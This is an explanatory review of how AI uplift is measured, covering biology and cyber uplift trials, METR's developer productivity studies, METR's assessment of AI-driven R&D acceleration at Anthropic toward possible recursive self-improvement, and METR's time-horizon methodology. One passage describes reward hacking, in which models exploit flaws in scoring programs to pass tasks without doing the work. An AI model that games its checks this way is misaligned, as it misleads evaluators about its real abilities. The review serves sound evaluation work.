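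Hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, though. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling and visual judgement. They did worst on assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the right sequences and materials, which people can do at a computer. Hong and colleagues found that people with models asked for their first materials sooner than controls did, but didn't ask for the correct ones any sooner. A model that made fewer errors in these choices might have had a larger effect even if participants' manual skill hadn't improved.

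An exam question describes a problem in technical terms and often lists possible answers. But a novice in a laboratory must notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and judge whether the advice is right. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do this, which would make a model's exam scores a poor guide to how much it can help them.

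The tests may also have favoured models because they required information that was hard to find with a search engine. On the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper at the start. People with models scored 53% and controls scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think that supplying the paper removed much of the advantage of having a model. This is plausible, but only 15 people did the task, and part of the question was missing from their instructions. If the explanation is correct, models would help less where good instructions are already online, as they are for many basic laboratory techniques.

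Participants may also have used the models poorly. On one molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most people tried to check what the models told them, but about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who are unsure which answer is right may reject the correct one and lose the benefit of it.

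The laboratory evidence on this point is less clear. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from better use. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, and the number of questions someone asks is a poor measure of how good the questions are.

The models' errors and the difference in task format seem to explain more of the gap than chance does. Neither trial can separate these two explanations, because no participants did both kinds of task. A trial could separate them by testing the same people on written questions about a procedure and then asking them to carry it out.

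### Developers' own trials

AI developers also run uplift trials before releasing models, and some report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Most of the published results come from Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. These results contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

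Anthropic has since tested people with far more training. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level expertise planned how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes a trial with 33 participants of similar expertise. Those with a model averaged 0.64 and controls averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

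These results suggest that models substantially improve experts' written plans. They do not show how often those plans would succeed in practice, because participants did no laboratory work. A higher score could mean that a plan no longer had any fatal errors, or that it had five instead of ten. The number of fatal errors left in each plan would be more informative than the average score.

Outsiders can check little of this work. A system card gives average scores and a summary but not the participants' plans, partly because the plans could help an attacker. Readers can't regrade the plans or see whether one unusually skilled participant raised the average. The companies also choose which results to publish. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4, for example, mentions an uplift trial but gives neither its results nor the number of participants.

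The Active Site trial was more open. Hong and colleagues published their analysis plan and code, so outsiders can repeat the analysis to look for errors. An independent statistician carried out the random assignment. But one of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up and which had a representative on the advisory board. Staff from several developers also helped design and run the study. The funders did not have authority over the design.

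Developers could make their trials easier to trust, without publishing dangerous material, by giving an independent researcher confidential access to the tasks, the anonymised plans and the grades. The researcher would be free to publish a judgement on whether the reported result was sound.

### Novices or experts

Some researchers object that trials with novices study the wrong people. A novice who becomes twice as capable may still be far from producing a weapon, while a trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps. Experts can also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. On this view, models will make experts dangerous before novices, so trials with novices will reveal the problem too late.

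There is some evidence that experts gain more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy more than students', and it raised the completeness of experts' answers by 0.82 points out of 10, compared with 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, so the difference between experts and students may have been due to chance. Anthropic's 2026 trial provides stronger evidence that experts benefit, but it had no matching group of novices, so it can't show who benefits more.

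Scientific training does not always protect people from a model's mistakes. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked trained biologists to predict the dangers of a technology they did not know well. Those with access to models did slightly worse than those without, though not significantly so, and false information from the models misled some of them. An expert working outside their own speciality may be almost as dependent on a model as a novice is.

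Hong and colleagues also examined whether people with more laboratory experience gained more from models when growing cells. They found no significant difference, though the estimated gain was slightly smaller for more experienced people. But nearly all their participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists.

The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose 10 trained biologists and 1,000 novices each attempted an attack. If models raised the biologists' success rate from 20% to 40%, there would be 2 more successful attacks. A much smaller improvement among the novices, from 0 to 0.5%, would lead to 5 more.

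The answer therefore depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack and how close they already are to success. Nobody knows either well. The number of novices matters little if they still fail at essential steps even with a model, but if models bring them within reach of success, even a small gain per person could matter a great deal.

A null result among novices can't show that a model is safe to give to experts, and a large gain among experts doesn't mean that novices could now do the same work. Developers need trials with both groups, and probably with people between them, such as graduate students who know the techniques but have never worked with viruses.

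### Where trials are missing

By mid-2026, researchers and developers had published about a dozen controlled trials of AI uplift in biology. Most tested written plans or answers. Besides the trials by Active Site and Los Alamos, Hong and colleagues cite hands-on laboratory studies by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which were small, short or both. No published trial appears to have tested experts in a wet lab, even though experts are most likely to be able to act on a model's advice.

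No wet-lab trial of models released in 2026 appears to have been published, either. The newest models in the Active Site trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. Later models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants' DNA assembly, and users may have become better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. The result is a baseline for mid-2025, and how much the effect has changed since then is unknown.

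Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial as models improve. It suggests that future trials could also test people with more training, other practical skills such as chemical synthesis, and specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would be especially useful because researchers could compare the results directly with those from 2025.

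There is even less public evidence on cyberattacks. Meta described one comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on an earlier family of models. Sixty-two employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, attempted one simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one using both the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experienced group nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

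That result is hard to interpret because everyone used the model second. Practice could have improved their performance, or a harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit. The model is also more than two years old. No randomised trial of cyber uplift on the scale of Active Site's appears to be public.

For cyberattacks, evaluators more often test a model on its own than with human attackers, since the whole attack can take place on a computer. But many attackers would work alongside a model, correcting its mistakes and choosing its targets. Even if a model can carry out an attack unaided, a test without people can't measure how much those attackers gain or how much skill they still need.

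## Measuring uplift in software work and AI research

AI companies write a great deal of code to train and test their models, so tools that speed up programmers could also bring dangerous models sooner. METR has measured this kind of uplift in ordinary software projects and, more recently, estimated its effect inside Anthropic.

### METR's developer trials

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had, on average, five years' experience with the projects they worked on. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks, so they could compare the same people's work with and without AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

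Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The result applies to developers working on mature projects they already knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. A newcomer to the same code might have gained more, because an AI tool could explain things these developers already knew.

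METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the first trial, the interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI.

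METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls these data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Its main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

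A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, or by 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers the other seven and measures a cut from 70 hours to 60, or 14%.

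Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest tasks, the ones they completed without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would look less useful than it was. Others used agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps, and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

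Some developers also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, which a comparison of hours doesn't capture. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect. That is a reasonable conclusion about the missing people and tasks, but timing errors and differences in quality could have biased the estimate in either direction.

### Trials of an indispensable tool

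These problems get worse as tools improve. People who gain more from AI are less willing to work without it, so a trial tends to lose those with the largest gains. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If only sceptics will join, the trial can only measure AI's effect on sceptics, even with perfect randomisation.

The control condition also changes as developers come to rely on AI. In early 2025, many developers without AI were working much as they always had. Someone who has spent a year giving most of their programming to agents may be out of practice, or may have organised a whole project around them. A study that takes the agents away would then measure how much that person loses without a tool they depend on, which could be more than they gained by adopting it. This would make AI look more useful than it is, the opposite of the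 bias that arises when enthusiasts are missing from a study.

METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules, though they would cover less of a developer's normal work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding tasks back, but the researchers would have to choose tasks that resemble real work. METR could also assign each person to use AI on all tasks or on none. That would remove much of the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and 57 developers would provide only 57 results instead of more than 800.

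Researchers could instead compare a new tool with an older one. Fewer people would refuse to take part in such a study, but it would not measure the new tool's total uplift.

### Surveys and transcripts

The easiest alternative to a trial is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by a median of 3 times. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger, because people who can do small jobs faster often do more of them. An analyst who produces ten charts in the time one used to take works ten times as fast, but if colleagues need only one chart, the other nine add little value.

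Respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR saw reason to remove only 3% of respondents for anomalies, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In March 2025, METR was running the trial in which developers believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down. That trial studied a different group and measured time rather than value, so it doesn't contradict the survey, but it is a good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains.

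Companies also survey their own staff. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and pointed to its earlier evidence that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Transcripts record what people asked a coding agent to do and how it responded, so they depend less on memory. An analyst or another AI model reads each one, estimates how long the person would have needed alone, and compares this with the time the person actually spent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes automated transcript analysis among its alternatives to randomised trials.

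The main weakness of this method is that nobody did the same work without AI, so the time it would have taken is a guess. Transcripts also cover only the work people chose to give to an agent. That is probably the work it does best, so people are likely to save less time on the rest.

People also ask agents to do things they would never have done themselves. A programmer might spend ten minutes getting an agent to build a tool that would have taken five hours to write by hand. If they would not have built it otherwise, they have gained a tool but have not saved five hours. A transcript may also leave out time the programmer later spends correcting the agent's mistakes.

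### Counting output

Researchers can avoid asking about time by counting what people produce. In February 2026, METR noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing about 4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The figure shows how widely people use the tool, but it is weak evidence of uplift, since people might have made many of the same changes themselves.

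An increase in total output is better evidence, but AI can inflate that too. When code takes less effort to write, people write more code of little value, and an AI model may use 200 lines where a person would have used 100.

Counting discoveries comes closer to measuring useful results. METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people look for them, and companies may keep their most valuable ones secret.

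The amount of code written can still support a rough estimate of uplift. Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's first time-horizon paper, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers.

Eight times as much code usually produces less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and each additional piece of code tends to be worth less. Economists often allow for this with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the multiplier on total output is the multiplier on code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Output is then multiplied by 8^(1/2), or about 2.8, if coding is half of the work, and by 8^(1/3), or 2, if it is a third.

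These results depend on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which Kwa assumed. If AI-written code is twice as long for the same purpose, the real increase is only fourfold, and the two estimates fall to 2 and about 1.6. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He also notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

### The slope of a capability index

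Researchers can also measure how quickly a company's models improve on a capability index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. This doesn't require estimating how much time anyone saved. If a company's best models gained 10 points a year before a certain date and 19 points a year after it, progress on the index became 1.9 times as fast.

This method leaves out work that doesn't lead to better models, such as code nobody needs. But a steeper slope could have many causes. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. Separate trends for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, and for other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Their arrival coincided with more reinforcement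 learning (training by reward) and more computing power for each answer. Any of these changes could have steepened the trend without AI doing any of the research.

The slope also depends on the choice of tests. The fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from results on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher on software tests and lower on mathematics tests than their general index would suggest. A constant advantage in software would raise every Claude model's score without changing the slope. But if a company increasingly trains its models on the kinds of task in the index, their scores will rise faster than their general ability.

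A point on the index must also represent the same amount of improvement throughout the scale. If a 10-point gain represents less real improvement among strong models than among weak ones, progress can look faster when it isn't.

### From time saved to faster progress

Even an accurate measurement of one worker's time saving doesn't show how much faster an organisation works. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes 55 days (5 + 50), so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so it could never go more than twice as fast.

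Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of work AI speeds up | That part 3 times faster | That part 10 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
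| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI does its part of the work quickly, making it even faster adds little. The overall speedup then depends more on how much of the work still proceeds at the old speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals, so people must still decide which experiments are worth running.

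Limited computing power can also slow research. A researcher may write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but the experiment might still take a week to run. If everyone prepares experiments faster, more of them will compete for the same chips. Each researcher is then more productive at programming, but the company completes few additional experiments.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, which they may not. They could replace slow tasks with ones that AI does well, for instance by testing many quick variations of an idea instead of spending weeks choosing one. AI could also write software that gets more use out of each chip. Either change would make the overall speed-up larger than the formula's estimate. But if researchers have to check the AI's work, the part of their work that AI does not speed up grows.

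A company's work can speed up a great deal while people remain essential to it. In its May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since used several of these methods together to study the acceleration of AI R&D inside Anthropic. Its researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

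*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data it could see. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, records of code output and spending on AI agents, headcounts, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases, and the interviews excluded some topics.

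Two Anthropic employees collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work throughout. METR believes they know as much about measuring AI R&D acceleration as anyone at the company. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also made METR depend on the company to find and explain much of the evidence.

The main public evidence is how fast Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of test performance. Since October 2025, their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on these tests in the past year as in the two years before it.

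Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

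METR also weighed all its evidence together and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval for the index alone. Scripps News reports that METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty.

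METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, according to Infobae, but said this share was highly uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as in the earlier period and the contributions are additive, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2, so progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

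Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and did not yet do much of it independently. METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

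By Amdahl's law, a worker who does the same mix of tasks 12 times as fast must have handed at least 92% of the original work to AI, even if AI does its share instantly. That seems high for people who still choose the goals and check the results. Even if the polls were right, the company might only double its pace, because staff might be 12 times as fast at only about 55% of the work and take as long as before on the rest.

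METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or computing power. It saw no evidence of significant ones and warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### Objections to the estimate

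Anthropic has grown quickly, so its models might have improved faster because the company had more chips and staff. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing in the earlier period, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. More staff or more computing power for experiments could still have contributed. METR had data on both and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but readers have to rely on its judgement.

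The comparison may also overstate the past year's acceleration. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model until February 2025, so the period before October 2025 includes many months without a technique that appears to have sped up progress. If the typical rate of progress was 1.3 times the rate METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

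Tasks in the index are also easy to check, and METR accepts that this could exaggerate the models' improvement. Companies can more easily train models on problems with clear right answers, but much real research has no such answers. METR therefore limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. It also noted that it could be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

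Anthropic does not dispute the general finding. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

METR does not seem to have expected this result. According to thezvi, its team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it expected, though it could still be wrong.

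### The dispute over the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's findings did depend on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

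McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to accelerate too, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. This is a serious argument for hiding particular techniques. It is less convincing for hiding broad totals, such as how quickly staff numbers had grown, although competitors might learn something even from those.

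The public case is detailed and based mainly on the index. The private case may be stronger, but readers can't assess it. The index result is good evidence that Anthropic's test scores have risen faster. The public evidence that AI caused most of the increase is weaker, because it relies heavily on interviews, surveys and METR's confidence that training compute was not responsible.

The two organisations also disagreed about Anthropic's earlier public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that its research had sped up significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall figure above 2 plausible.

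METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was consistent with its central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

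Some observers want more people to see the full assessment. Thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR may be able to publish more in future. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement from October 2026 that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's prior approval, but Anthropic can still redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

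## How a time horizon is measured, step by step

METR still follows most of the procedure that Kwa and colleagues introduced, which begins with building the task suite.

### Building the task suite

The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each designed to take an expert about eight hours.

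The other 66 tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute and would otherwise have had no measurable horizon.

| Human time | Example task | What work of this length amounts to |
|---|---|---|
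| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names | A single decision |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | A small part of a paid job |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | One of the easiest meaningful steps in a software project |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working from examples | One of the smallest projects worth paying for on its own |
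| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster | A substantial software project |

An HCAST task consists of instructions, any files needed to begin, and a program that scores the result. A person or model can do all the work by typing commands and editing text. Kwa and colleagues wanted realistic tasks that a professional with a few years' experience could finish, and they confirmed that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions.

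The suite is still not a random sample of software work. METR says it mostly builds tasks that current models fail but that models might be able to do within a year or two, which could bias the selection.

METR keeps most tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. In the revised suite, TH1.1, METR has published the instructions and solutions for all five RE-Bench tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and one of the 66 short tasks.

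### Timing people

The people METR timed on HCAST tasks averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues count 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded.

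A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes an hour and the other takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. METR says using the ordinary average would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

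METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

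METR timed the other two sets of tasks differently. People who attempted RE-Bench tasks aimed for the best possible result, so METR assigned each of these tasks a length of eight hours. To pass, a model had to match the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. METR employees did the SWAA tasks on a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. They did each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in-the-blank task three times.

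METR had no usable human completion times for 21 of the HCAST tasks in TH1, so researchers estimated their lengths from informal test runs or from similar tasks that people had completed.

Both estimated and timed task lengths are imprecise. When METR checked its estimates against tasks that people had later completed, about 80% were within a factor of 4 of the true length. About 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of 3, and averaging several attempts reduces that error.

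These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose ten tasks each take 8 hours, but METR's estimates range from 3 to 25 hours. The tasks with the longest estimates are then the ones METR overestimated most. A model that passes them gets credit for 20-hour tasks when it has only done 8-hour ones, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. The sample is small for any one task, and METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If a more suitable group took half as long on every task, every model's horizon would also halve. The growth rate would stay the same, because early and late models would shift by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people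 would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%. The growth rate could be wrong if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Running the model

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to an agent program, often called a scaffold. The program gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, and returns the output so the model can choose its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text.

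The model gets the same tools the people had, and testers don't tailor the scaffold to individual tasks in the main suite. In the original study, GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to use the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero.

A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR later described using six, which comes to roughly 1,000 runs per model. These runs could in theory finish in a day, but software failures and checks mean the process takes at least one or two weeks.

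### Scoring and weighting

Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have a single right answer, but others produce a score, and for those METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. If the task is to reduce an error rate, for example, a run passes only if the error falls below a set level. On HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target that METR gave the people it timed.

Partial progress usually receives no credit, which makes the most difference on RE-Bench. A model that achieves most of the improvement an expert would make in eight hours fails, just like a model that achieves none.

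METR also checks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary.

Some tasks are variations on one idea, such as building crosswords of different sizes. METR groups these into families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the family has a total weight of 4. The square root is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. If all tasks had equal weight, the family would count 16 times as much as a task that is the only one in its family. If all families had equal weight, it would count only as much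 as that one task, even though 16 tasks provide more information.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task. It describes the relationship between them with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
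- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task's length equals the horizon, log h − log t is zero and p is 50%. The difference is positive for shorter tasks, which moves p towards 100%, and negative for longer tasks, which moves p towards 0%.

With natural logarithms, the formula can also be written in terms of the odds of success:

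p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

The odds of success depend only on the ratio between the task length and the horizon. For a given model, doubling the task length from 10 minutes to 20 minutes reduces the odds by the same factor as doubling it from 10 hours to 20 hours.

METR fits h and β for each model separately, choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. In practice, a computer searches for the values that maximise this sum over all tasks:

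Σ w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

Here w is the task's weight, S is the share of the model's runs that passed, and p is the probability from the curve. The sum falls sharply when the model fails a task that the curve gives it a near-certain chance of passing, so failures on very easy tasks are surprisingly important.

The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. They normally estimate a question's difficulty from the test-takers' own answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which lets it express a model's ability in minutes and hours.

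This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Across the suite, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for models barely increases as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

### A worked example

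METR's first published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models have longer horizons, but these two numbers are enough to reconstruct the model's whole curve.

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With the two horizons, the odds formula becomes (289 ÷ 27)^β = 4. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives β = ln 4 ÷ ln 10.7 = 1.386 ÷ 2.371, or about 0.585.

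For a one-hour task, the odds of success are (289 ÷ 60)^0.585, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a success rate of 71%. For a 16-hour task, the odds are (289 ÷ 960)^0.585, or about 0.5 to 1, which is 33%. Each time a task's length doubles, the odds fall by a third.

The table compares these results with an invented model that has the same 50% horizon but a steeper slope.

| Task length | Success with β = 0.585 (Opus 4.5) | Success with β = 1 (invented model) |
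|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 83% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 23% |

The hypothetical model is more reliable on short tasks and less reliable on long ones, but a chart of 50% horizons would show the two models as equal.

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though its 50% horizon is nearly five hours. The 95% and 99% figures deserve little weight because METR didn't measure them separately. Two parameters, h and β, determine the whole curve, so the 95% point depends partly on how the model did on tasks lasting many hours. If success doesn't follow a logistic curve exactly, the error can be large far from the 50% point.

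The suite also changes from SWAA to HCAST tasks at around two minutes. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates there, which one smooth curve can't reproduce.

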